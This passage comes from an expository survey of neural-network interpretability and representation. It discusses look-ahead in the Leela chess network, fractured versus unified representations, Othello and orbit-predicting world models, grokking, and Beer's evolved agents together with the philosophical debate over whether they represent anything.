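All these studies used positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. The first two moves land on the same square in 83 per cent of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, mainly because of sacrifices. Their results were weaker when the squares differed. The team also chose board changes that would affect Leela but not the weaker network. These choices are reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, which is all the researchers claim. But the 92 per cent accuracy and the large patching effects don't measure how much Leela relies on look-ahead in an ordinary game.

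The steering results imply that the network forgot about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles in the general set, or 4.5 per cent. These account for about two fifths of its failures there. Dividing the 8,648 forgotten puzzles by the sum of 8,648 and 23,601 gives a misleading rate of more than a quarter, because that total leaves out easy puzzles and puzzles that no layer solved. The rate in ordinary games may well be lower than in the general set, since puzzles are chosen for their surprising winning moves. The last layer, which causes most of the forgetting, also raises the network's tournament rating by about 600 points.

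Forgotten puzzles also turned up in four other Leela networks. The experiments on look-ahead and steering, however, cover only one.

### Did the network know the answer?

A mechanism can work without determining the network's output. Suppose policy B in the corridor gives "left" a score of 2 when the coin is on the left, but a final step always adds 3 to "right". The agent would still compute the coin's position, but it would walk right in all 90 layouts, like policy A. Changing its coin activation would change the scores but never the move. Similarly, we can't conclude from Leela's wrong move that its look-ahead failed, or predict its move just from finding look-ahead.

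Leela could be said to have found the winning move in the forgotten puzzles, but not to have known that it won. It resembles a chess player who calculated a sacrifice, distrusted it and played safe. In the queen example, the value head gives Black a 96 per cent chance of losing, and a player who knew they had a forced mate in two wouldn't think they were almost certain to lose. The steering results do give some support to the view that Leela knew the answer and failed to use it, a failure of performance rather than competence. The researchers made the same change in every position, so that change couldn't have supplied the correct move.

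Another possibility is that only one part of the network knew the answer. This fits the evidence better, and it follows Beckmann and Queloz's advice to ask which mechanisms handle a task rather than whether the whole model understands. But a part can rank the right move top without knowing the answer, as layer 0 does by favouring captures. The later layers differ in that they represent the moves that follow and use them to support the first one. It is accurate to say that these layers represent the winning line, but saying that they know it wins would require evidence that something in them marks it as winning, which the experiments don't provide.

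The view that information counts as knowledge only if it controls action is too strict if taken literally. A driver may know that a road is closed and still turn into it out of habit. Control also comes in degrees, since look-ahead raised the probability of the queen's winning move even though the network chose another. A more plausible requirement is that the information would guide action in suitable circumstances, such as when the driver is paying attention or is asked about the road.

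The suitable circumstances are harder to specify for Leela. With enough search, the full engine usually finds the forgotten move, but it does this by trying the move and evaluating the resulting position, which adds new information rather than just revealing an answer the network already had. Steering doesn't try out any moves, but it requires someone to alter the network's activations, and it makes aggressive moves more likely whether or not they are correct. The case that Leela knew the answer is therefore weak, even where there is good evidence that it computed the winning line.

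## Networks that behave alike but differ inside

The chess experiments examined parts of a single network. Another way to find out what internal structure contributes is to compare networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. Policies B and C in the corridor are an invented example. For *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), researchers trained several real policies to imitate the same expert and verified that all of them moved between states with identical probabilities, although their internal representations differed. When conditions changed, a combination of these policies could outperform the individual ones. Combining policies that always agree gains nothing, so these must have started to disagree in the new conditions.

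Most of the detailed comparisons involve networks that aren't policies. These networks draw a picture, predict orbits or continue a game, so it is easier to say exactly what they should have learned.

### One skull from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same image of a skull. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also plot any unit's activation at every point to see what it contributes.

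One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose favourites from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm produced altered copies of the networks that drew them, without a set target. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form that does exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network, with the same layered design but random starting weights, to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked the same.

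In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most units show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture without producing any recognisable variation. They chose which examples to print, but they published the full set.

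Researchers call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes one thing in several disconnected places, for example by handling the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled because the same weights affect features that should vary independently. In a network trained to draw an apple, for instance, changing a single weight often alters the stem, body and colour together. The opposite is a unified, factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

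The two faults can occur separately. Policy C, the lookup table, is completely fractured because it uses 90 entries to do what policy B does with one comparison. But it isn't entangled at all, since changing one entry doesn't affect the other 89.

### Whether the skull is a fair example

If a network's meaningful quantities are spread over many units, looking at single units and weights would make an orderly network seem chaotic. Kumar and colleagues therefore examined combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved skull still varied in recognisable ways, unlike the trained one.

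The evolved networks had an advantage, however, because visitors kept breeding from pictures whose offspring they found interesting. This favours networks in which small changes produce recognisable variations. Evolution alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce such networks. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of algorithm, given a finished Picbreeder image as its target, produced more bloated networks than the originals. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions for Picbreeder images, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection densities.

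A more serious objection is that we may learn little about larger networks from one that draws a single picture. Nothing in the skull network's training discouraged storing the two halves separately. A network that had to draw a million different skulls might have to use their common symmetry. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data could have this effect and suggest testing it.

Kumar and colleagues have only thin evidence from larger models. The language model GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. Its successor, GPT-4, didn't make this mistake. They point out that GPT-4's success doesn't show whether it has one procedure for adding or merely covers more cases.

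The architecture of a policy can rule out some kinds of fracture. A convolutional policy uses the same weights at every position, so it can't learn one rule for the left of the board and another for the right. But it doesn't have to share weights between directions. The Sokoban network has a separate version of its route-extending rule for each direction. These versions differ slightly, which is why the network favoured "down" over "right" when both routes were equally good.

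### Training on half of the problem

If two networks behave alike, differences in their internal structure don't matter while both are frozen, but they start to matter when someone trains the networks further. Further training often damages what a network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether unified networks forget less.

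Their simplest example is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built unified networks by hand and trained others from scratch. They then repeatedly trained each network on positive values of x only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original. When they tested the networks on negative values afterwards, the unified ones had forgotten substantially less. Networks that draw pictures showed a similar difference.

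A small example separates the effects of fracture and entanglement. Let [x] equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A unified network can compute k([x] + [−x]), where the single weight k sets both slopes. Training the right side to a slope of 1.2 changes the left side too, and training it back restores both. A fractured network can compute a[x] + b[−x], with a separate weight for each side. Training on the right changes only a, so the network keeps what it learned on the left. But if the correct slope has changed on both sides, the left side stays wrong. Fracture by itself therefore stops new learning from spreading, while entanglement damages old learning.

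Training can also destroy the unified structure if the new data break the symmetry or the new slope is too far from the old one, and Lehman and Stanley don't claim otherwise.

Researchers who retrain a policy face the same issue. When Armstrong and colleagues retrained their CoinRun agent to collect coins, it evidently kept its ability to run and jump, which suggests that this ability wasn't badly entangled with its tendency to head right.

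### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Newton later derived these orbits from laws that also applied to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns anything like Newton's law of gravity. Their test had four steps:

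1. They simulated planets moving round a sun under Newton's laws and recorded the positions at regular intervals, producing 10 million sequences. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of symbols.
2. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next symbols. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that predictions account for) above 0.9999.
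3. They trained this network further to output the force on a planet, using orbits from our solar system and the true force at 1 per cent of the points. A network that already computed forces should need few examples, but its predictions were poor.
4. They trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

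Newton's formula is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. On five samples of solar systems, the program produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five didn't include the distance. When the researchers instead trained a network on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from that network's predictions every time.

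Vafa and colleagues also trained copies of the orbit network on 100 small artificial tasks, whose answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for very similar ones. The network had no strong inductive bias towards Newtonian physics, meaning no strong tendency to generalise from a few examples in line with Newton's theory.

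The search program always returns its best formula, even when nothing sensible fits, so the strange formulas don't show that the network contains five laws. Predicting the force also requires knowing the planet's mass, which an orbit hardly reveals. The sun's pull on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but so is the planet's resistance to acceleration, so the mass cancels out. The comparison network received the masses directly. But the lack of this information can't fully explain the strange formulas, because not knowing a planet's mass wouldn't hide the effect of distance.

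A policy could fail in the same way. It could predict well enough for its own task without computing the quantities that a different task would need. This doesn't conflict with the theorems about world models, because they assume a policy that is competent at many different goals.

### What changed when the network received better inputs

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three missing inductive biases.

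The problem began with the bins, because the network stores a list of numbers for each one and these numbers start out random. Two neighbouring bins are therefore initially no more alike than two distant ones. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these lists only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. The recovered points of a circular orbit formed four blurred clouds. A network needs a planet's accurate position to calculate its distance from the sun. Using fewer bins helped, as did giving the network ordinary numbers instead of bins.

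When the network predicted positions as ordinary numbers instead of bins, each prediction became part of the input for the next, and small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, the network predicted orbits better than the best versions with bins.

The network still didn't compute forces accurately when it was given a long history of positions. In Newton's theory, the current position and the one before it are enough to calculate the next. Liu and colleagues therefore limited how many past positions the network received, and probed its activations for the force and the dimensions of the ellipse.

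| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler might have done, but it calculates something close to Newton's force when given only two positions.

The two-position result is less surprising than it may seem. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

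2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × (acceleration).

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and gravity supplies the third. In a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 (M is the sun's mass) and Δt = 0.2, a planet at x = 1 would next reach x = 1.0199 if it continued in a straight line, but it reaches 0.9801. The difference is 0.0398, and the formula's last term gives 0.04. A network that predicts well from two positions must compute something very close to this term.

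Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than the original study. Their evidence for forces comes from probes, which show that the force can be read from the activations but not that the network would use it in a new task. The network with the long history also predicted ordinary orbits more accurately.

The force-based network should do better if something pushed the planet off course. It would need only two positions after the push, while an ellipse fitted to the whole history would mix positions from before and after. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks would have this kind of advantage in unfamiliar situations.

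These results suggest that the form of a policy's input and the length of its memory affect which internal structure it develops in training. The maze solver and the Sokoban network receive grids that already encode which squares are adjacent, so they don't have to learn a spatial map from unrelated symbols.

### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, a player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT learned to continue lists of moves without seeing a board, so it has to work out a lot from each list to predict legal moves.

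*Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that linear probes of a game-playing model were poor at reading whether each square was black, white or empty. A small neural-network probe did much better, and editing the board represented inside the model changed its moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is therefore "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns, and a linear probe can't easily make that switch. When the discs were relabelled as "mine" and "yours", linear probes worked, and so did simple linear edits. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the edits that the network's representation of the board causally determines its moves.

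The dispute is about how the network works out the board. In a 2024 forum post that Kumar and colleagues cite, jylin04 and colleagues argued that the network uses many local rules. Under one of them, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as "theirs". The rule is right when the new disc captures along that row as far as D4. But it depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on whose discs they are, so it can be wrong when the move captured in another direction instead.

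*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer Othello network. A single layer has little capacity to play through a long game move by move, so this result is consistent with the idea that many rough local rules can produce a fairly accurate representation of the board.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their transfer test to Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a small sample and checked whether different lists of moves leading to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, while one without Othello training scored 0.71. Learning to play had not made the transformer more likely to use the board as a basis for new tasks.

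Instead, the networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When trained to output the whole board, one type of network often produced a board with some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

A simpler experiment shows why a network that fails this test may still be tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of steps along a row of up to five squares, much like the corridor. Squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, because only the end squares block a step. Yet a recurrent network has to distinguish them in its memory, because a step left reaches the end from square 2 but not from square 3. A transformer can reread the whole list at every step and work out its position only when it matters. This may explain why the recurrent networks did better. One common type scored 0.78 for treating the same square the same way, compared with 0.48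 for the transformer, although both always predicted legal moves. Policies with recurrent memory may have the same advantage.

The two sides of the Othello dispute are therefore compatible. The edits show that the network represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves. The analysis of its rules concerns how it updates the representation, and a model of how moves change the board can consist of many rules. The transfer test also shows that the network doesn't readily use this model for anything else.

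### Grokking

A network can also replace memorised answers with a compact algorithm. The network that learned addition modulo 113 by treating numbers as angles did this. It got its training examples right long before it could handle new ones, a pattern called grokking.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example with division modulo 97, which has 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible problems. A transformer got at least 99 per cent of its training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the remaining problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99 per cent only after about 79,000. The early and late versions of the network behave almost identically on the training problems, so anyone who looked only at those would miss the change.

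The change inside the network is gradual, and regular patterns begin to form in the activations well before accuracy on new problems rises. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks usually become less complex during the transition, as if the compact solution were replacing the stored examples.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether encouraging regular patterns would make a network generalise sooner. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. With this penalty, the median run generalised in about a twelfth as many training steps. Both versions also had weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that is known to speed up grokking. This is better evidence than the gradual appearance of patterns alone, because the researchers increased the pressure towards regularity and generalisation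 came sooner. The step count excludes training the second network, and the penalty may have helped in other ways too.

Grokking isn't guaranteed, and even large models don't always learn a single algorithm. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of the language model Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough estimate for numbers of about that size. The networks trained on modular arithmetic also had an unusually tidy problem with a short exact solution. Learning to play Sokoban or cross a house may have no such solution. But a policy that constantly trains on new levels can't succeed for long by memorising them, so it is under pressure to generalise from the start.

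### Which differences predict failure

A set of local rules is most likely to fail in situations that were rare in training, because each rule needs its own examples. Its failures may look haphazard, like GPT-3's trouble with farm animals. A single rule can work in situations that training never included, but if it is wrong in one of them, it will be wrong wherever the same condition holds. Policy A's rule, for example, is wrong whenever the coin is on the left.

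Lehman and Stanley make a similar point with the V-shaped graph. Between −1 and 1, y = |x| matches one section of a repeating zigzag. A network could learn either pattern in a unified way and would extend it neatly beyond that range, but the two patterns differ there. A unified network therefore behaves more systematically in new conditions, but not necessarily correctly.

To predict success, we also need to know whether the quantity a network computes will still be relevant. For example, the ellipse that summarises an undisturbed orbit well becomes a poor summary after a push. We can't tell whether the quantity will stay relevant from how tidy the representation is or how high the network scored in training.

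### Whether many rules can amount to understanding

Suppose a network has a separate Othello rule for each square where a player can place a disc, each direction and each possible number of trapped discs. There are 60 playable squares, since the four central ones start out full, and counting the lines that fit on the board gives 960 rules. Together they update every possible position exactly. Each square can be empty, black or white, so there are 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, ways to fill the board, though most never occur in play. A network with these 960 rules would be very different from Block's conversation machine, which stores a separate answer for every case.

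A network with many rules would also pass most of the tests for representation. Its internal board would carry information and guide its moves, and the board would sometimes be wrong if the rules were only approximate, as Othello-GPT's seem to be. If having many rules ruled out any understanding, people would often fail the same standard, since we also rely on rules of thumb.

A network that stores the 960 rules separately does not represent the connection between them. All 960 are instances of one principle, which applies in eight directions from any square. If diagonal captures no longer counted, a network that used the general principle could drop four directions, but the network with separate rules would have to unlearn 328 of them. Training it on one corner of the board would not correct the rules for the rest.

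So a large set of rules can amount to some understanding of particular situations without a grasp of the principle behind them. The Sokoban network is between these two cases. Its rules cover every square, but retraining it to push boxes to the right differently need not change how it pushes them to the left.

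## Evolved agents with a handful of neurons

In most of the networks discussed so far, researchers found internal states that carried information about a board, a route or a piece of cheese. Randall Beer argues that some agents have no such states, even when researchers can examine every neuron. His main example is the fourteen-neuron agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds.

### Idealised agents and artificial evolution

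Beer wanted examples of what he calls minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises questions of interest to cognitive science. Telling two kinds of object apart is a good candidate. The philosopher Andy Clark notes in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* that such behaviour seems at first to suit a traditional explanation, in which the agent works through the problem in separate stages.

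Nobody can yet measure and control an animal's nervous system, body and surroundings all at once, but with a simulated agent this is easy. Beer compares his agents to Galileo's frictionless planes, which do not exist but made a principle of motion clear.

Harvey and Husbands recommended evolving robot controllers because designing complex ones by hand would become prohibitively difficult. Beer's further reason was that evolution selects only for overall performance, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance how the network should do the task. This matters because finding a circle detector in a network would mean little if the experimenter had put it there.

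His agents use continuous-time recurrent neural networks, whose neurons change smoothly and not in steps. Leaving out a scaling factor, neuron i follows the equation

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ.

Here sᵢ is the neuron's state, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ sets how easily neuron j becomes active, Iᵢ is any input from a sensor, and σ converts its argument to a number between 0 and 1. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron reacts. If a neuron with τ = 10 starts at 0 and receives only a constant input of 1, its state reaches 0.63 after 10 units of time. An object in Beer's simulation falls 30 units in that time, so the neuron's response lags behind the object's position.

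### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

The agent's body is a circle 30 units across that moves left and right while circles and diamonds fall from above, starting up to 50 units to either side of it. The falling circles are also 30 units across, and the diamonds have sides of 30 units, which makes them 42.4 units wide. The agent's eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees. When a ray meets an object, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input that is stronger for closer objects. The sensory neurons feed the interneurons, which also influence each other and drive the motor neurons. The left and right halves of the network mirror each other.

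Seven of Beer's fourteen evolutionary runs produced agents that scored over 90 per cent. The best agent, after 80 generations, scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 starting positions used in evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones. It always fails to avoid a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because everything is symmetrical and nothing makes it move to one side. It also misses some circles that start between the positions used in evolution.

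The agent first centres the object in its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent pauses on the second return sweep and then moves away. The two shapes look very similar through seven rays, and sweeping probably makes their small differences easier to detect.

Beer tested objects with some of the diamond's corners missing to find out which differences matter. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner facing the agent hardly mattered. When he varied the width of several kinds of shape, the agent generally switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33. The agent could be measuring an object's width and comparing it with a stored limit.

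### A decision spread over time

If the agent classified the object and then acted, there should be a moment after which changing the object makes no difference. Beer tested this by turning circles into diamonds, or the reverse, at different times during the fall, and found no sharp point of commitment. With circles, the agent was largely committed to a catch during its first sweep, uncommitted during later sweeps and committed again at each reversal. Its choice became stable only when the action was almost complete.

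The agent's commitment rises and falls with each sweep, which counts against the idea that it keeps a simple label for the object's shape. An agent that kept an up-to-date label would also respond to a late switch, but its commitment shouldn't vary with each sweep.

Beer explains the behaviour by calculating how fast the agent would eventually move if the object stayed at a given place in its view. In some places the agent would move to centre the object, in others it would move away, and if the object were in a region directly overhead, the agent would stop. As an object falls, it passes through these regions, and the neurons' slow responses carry the agent past the centre and back. A circle reaches the stopping region when the agent has little sideways motion left, so the agent stays beneath it. A wider object meets more of the rays, which enlarges the regions where the agent avoids it,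 so the agent moves away before it can settle. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

This account also explains why the agent mistakenly catches some shapes about 40 units wide, although it avoids most narrower ones down to about 33. Wider objects push the agent away earlier, and at certain widths one of its earlier passes under the object happens to coincide with the stopping region. From this, Beer predicted that catching would return in two more ranges of width. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found one range from about 48 to 55 and another starting at about 59. An agent that only compared width with a limit would have avoided all of these wider shapes.

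The last sweep towards a circle ends partly because interneuron 12 inhibits interneuron 9. When Beer cut this connection just as the circle entered the stopping region, the agent went past it and then avoided it. Removing interneuron 10 altogether did less damage, lowering the score on circles from 95.1 to 88.8 per cent and barely affecting diamonds.

Beer found no circle detector or corner detector, and no evidence that any combination of interneurons represented width. The same interneurons are active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. He concludes that the network by itself doesn't "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, and that the ability to distinguish them arises only as the network, body and object interact.

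His best support for this comes from holding objects still at different heights. At a height of 75, the agent centres a circle and avoids a diamond. At 50 it does the opposite, though it would hardly ever meet this situation in a normal fall. So even if some pattern of activity reliably led to a catch, we couldn't call it the network's sign for "circle" without saying how far away the object was. The network could still have information about shape and combine it with distance.

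### The case against representation

Brooks put his case against world models into practice by building robots from layers that connected sensing directly to action. Tim van Gelder made a similar argument using the governor James Watt designed for steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry metal balls. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. The governor does none of this, and van Gelder held that it has no representations either.

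The angle of the arms seems to represent the engine's speed, however. Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, sets out van Gelder's objections to this and William Bechtel's replies:

- Van Gelder argued that a correlation between angle and speed isn't enough. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that the valve also uses the angle as an indicator of speed.
- Van Gelder argued that the angle lags behind the speed, so the two don't strictly correlate. Bechtel replied that a representation can be wrong.
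- Van Gelder argued that the angle and the speed continually affect each other in a way too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel saw no reason why a representation couldn't interact with the thing it represents.

Hutson suggests that people resist calling the angle of the governor's arms a representation because the arms physically force the valve shut. He proposes asking whether something else could supply the same information, as an electronic speedometer could here. Bechtel has the stronger argument. But the governor is as simple as the thermostat, and Beer's agent is a harder case because nothing in it obviously corresponds to the arm angle.

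Beer's own argument is more general. An agent with any internal state can respond differently to the same input, depending on what happened before, and every physical system has internal states. If "representation" means only an internal state that correlates with something outside, the theory that minds work by manipulating representations says very little. He would accept the term for internal configurations that we can identify and interpret as standing for the agent's goals or surroundings. (Accounts based on function are stricter about correlation, since they also ask what selection preserved a state for.)

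The interaction between agent and environment can also produce behaviour that neither could produce alone. Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, evolved pairs of simulated agents that respond to each other's sounds. A smooth continuous system needs at least three variables to behave chaotically, so a two-neuron network can't do so alone. They report that coupling the agents gives their networks mathematical properties that the same networks couldn't have in isolation. This is a good reason to study the whole system, but it doesn't count against representation, since the path of someone following a map also depends on both the person and the streets.

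Another reply is that a representation need not be a fixed state. Van Gelder himself suggested that whole trajectories could represent things, and so could attractors, the states or patterns that a system settles into. One kind of attractor is a limit cycle, a loop that the system returns to after a small disturbance. Hutson cites Skarda and Freeman's proposal that each smell a rabbit has learned corresponds to a limit cycle in its olfactory bulb. On this view, it is a mistake to look for one neuron that represents "circle".

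The task may also favour Beer's conclusion, because the object never disappears while the agent is deciding. Clark and Toribio argued that representations matter most in tasks that depend on absent things or abstract features. Beer accepts some truth in this criticism and says he has begun work on tasks that need short-term memory.

### What a network knows beyond its sensors

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a way to measure representation without first finding the states responsible. Let E be some fact about the environment, M the state of the network's internal and output nodes, and S the state of its sensors. They define

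R = I(E:M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M),

which is how much M reduces the uncertainty about E when S is already known. They exclude information in the sensors because a camera's internal state matches the scene in front of it, yet the camera hasn't learned anything that will affect what it does.

Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and the sensors' current reading never shows which. The sensors leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the direction. If the network's memory always gives the correct direction, R is 1 bit, and if the memory is right 90 per cent of the time, R is 0.53 bits. If the internal nodes only copy the current reading, R is 0. If the reading shows the block's size half of the time, even a perfect memory for size would have an R of 0.5 bits, because the sensors supply the other 0.5 bits.

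The measure is less strict than the camera example suggests. A camera that also kept its previous picture would score a full bit for direction, because R includes everything the memory adds to the current reading, and the two pictures together show the direction even though neither does alone. The camera would score this bit even if nothing in it ever compared the pictures. R therefore measures the information available to a system, whether or not the system uses it.

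Marstaller and colleagues adapted Beer's task to test whether R increases during evolution. Blocks two or four squares wide fall diagonally on a 20 × 20 grid, and the agent has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. It has four upward-looking sensors with a blind spot in the middle. Only three of the eight possible readings reveal a block's size.

They evolved 200 populations each of artificial neural networks and Markov brains, whose nodes are either on or off and change according to logic gates. Both kinds of network had four sensors, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes, and evolution could change their wiring. Over 10,000 generations, performance and R rose in both. Eighteen Markov brains handled all 80 starting conditions correctly, while the best neural network handled 77.

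R was higher in the Markov brains, but the comparison is unfair. To calculate R, the researchers reduced each neural-network activation to 0 or 1, depending on its sign. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their argument holds only when the values are divided very finely. Reducing a continuous value to a single bit can lose information but never add it.

The evidence that R reflects something useful is also mixed. Final Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.55), but the correlation among the neural networks was −0.10, which could easily be chance. The Markov brains' movements came to depend less on the previous sensor reading and more on internal states, as one would expect if they were using what they had stored.

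In both kinds of network, R was higher for the state of the world one step earlier than for its current state, and higher still for two steps earlier. This fits the task, because an agent needs at least two readings to tell which way a block is moving. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that evolution produces the capacity to represent, and that representations form anew as each block falls.

They present these findings as a reply to Brooks, whose approach they think works only for problems that don't require past information or other context. They also say that their own task can't be solved without memory, but they don't show the data. In the version of the task they had adapted, van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, found that agents without memory could also cope when identical sensor readings required different responses,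 although agents that had memory used it. An agent that needs to tell such situations apart therefore doesn't always need to represent them internally.

Marstaller and colleagues also reduced one perfect Markov brain to eight logical formulas that describe exactly how each node changes. But they call its strategy opaque, because the formulas don't make clear how the network solves the task. They could still calculate how much each node represented about a block's size, side or direction. Several nodes often shared this information.

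### Where the information is stored

Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, compared this sharing in evolved Markov brains, simple recurrent networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have extra machinery for controlling what they store. They evolved 400 populations of each on a similar block-catching task and analysed the agents that never made a mistake.

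For each of the ten internal nodes, they calculated R separately for the block's size, location and direction. They then measured how "smeared" the information was by taking the smaller of the two values for each pair of facts and adding the results. A node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location has overlaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so it scores 0.7. A node with information about only one fact scores 0. A second score measures how far each fact is spread over different nodes.

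| Network | Perfect agents, out of 400 runs | Smearing | Resistance to sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov brain | 154 | Least | Highest |
| LSTM | 64 | Middle | Middle |
| Simple recurrent network | 130 | Most | Lowest |

All of these agents performed perfectly under normal conditions, but their performance differed when the researchers randomised some sensor readings. Hintze and colleagues conclude that smearing makes networks vulnerable to noise. This is plausible but weakly supported, because the trend comes from comparing the averages of three kinds of network that also differ in other ways. For instance, Markov brains have on-off nodes and sparse wiring, while the other two have continuous values and dense connections.

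The smearing score also treats each node separately, so it could make an orderly network look chaotic. Looking at single units could have the same effect with the skull networks.

Hintze and colleagues note that a simple recurrent network probably holds some information about its surroundings from the start, because its design carries activations forward, but it still has to evolve to use it. R is therefore a good measure of whether a network has information, the first of the five tests, but not of whether it uses that information, the second.

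### Loops in trained policies

These experiments used tiny, evolved networks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the dynamical approach to more conventional policies in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They trained three kinds of recurrent network on mazes and video games, some with an evolutionary method and others with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the maze task, the agent sees only the 3 × 3 area around it on a 10 × 10 grid. It attempts the same maze repeatedly, returning to the start each time but keeping its memory.

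After a few attempts, the agent settles on a route and its activations follow a closed loop. To test whether the loop is stable, the researchers ran two copies of the system from slightly different states and tracked the distance δ between them. The average of ln(δₜ₊₁/δₜ) is negative if the copies come together and positive if they move apart. This average was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for networks with random weights.

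A loop is less remarkable than it sounds, because any memory in which the effect of the starting state gradually fades will loop when its input repeats. For example, suppose a memory holds one number, halves it at every step and adds an input that alternates between 1 and 0. The number ends up alternating between about 1.33 and 0.67 whatever its starting value, because the effect of that value halves at every step. An agent that repeatedly walks the same route also receives repeating input, and Li and colleagues accept that the repeated attempts help to create the loops. But they point out that a lasting loop must also produce the actions that lead to the same observations again, and they found such loops in trained networks but not in random ones.

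Li and colleagues found that similar routes corresponded to loops whose centres were close together. This match held across ten dimensions, with correlations above 0.7 in each. For a random network made to produce the same actions, it held for only the first three.

They then edited the agent's memory by copying values from the loop for an optimal route into the dimensions that best matched the routes and randomising the rest. The agent typically settled on the optimal route after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 when it had to explore. Randomising only the best-matching dimensions removed this advantage. The position of the loop therefore carries information about the route, and the agent uses it.

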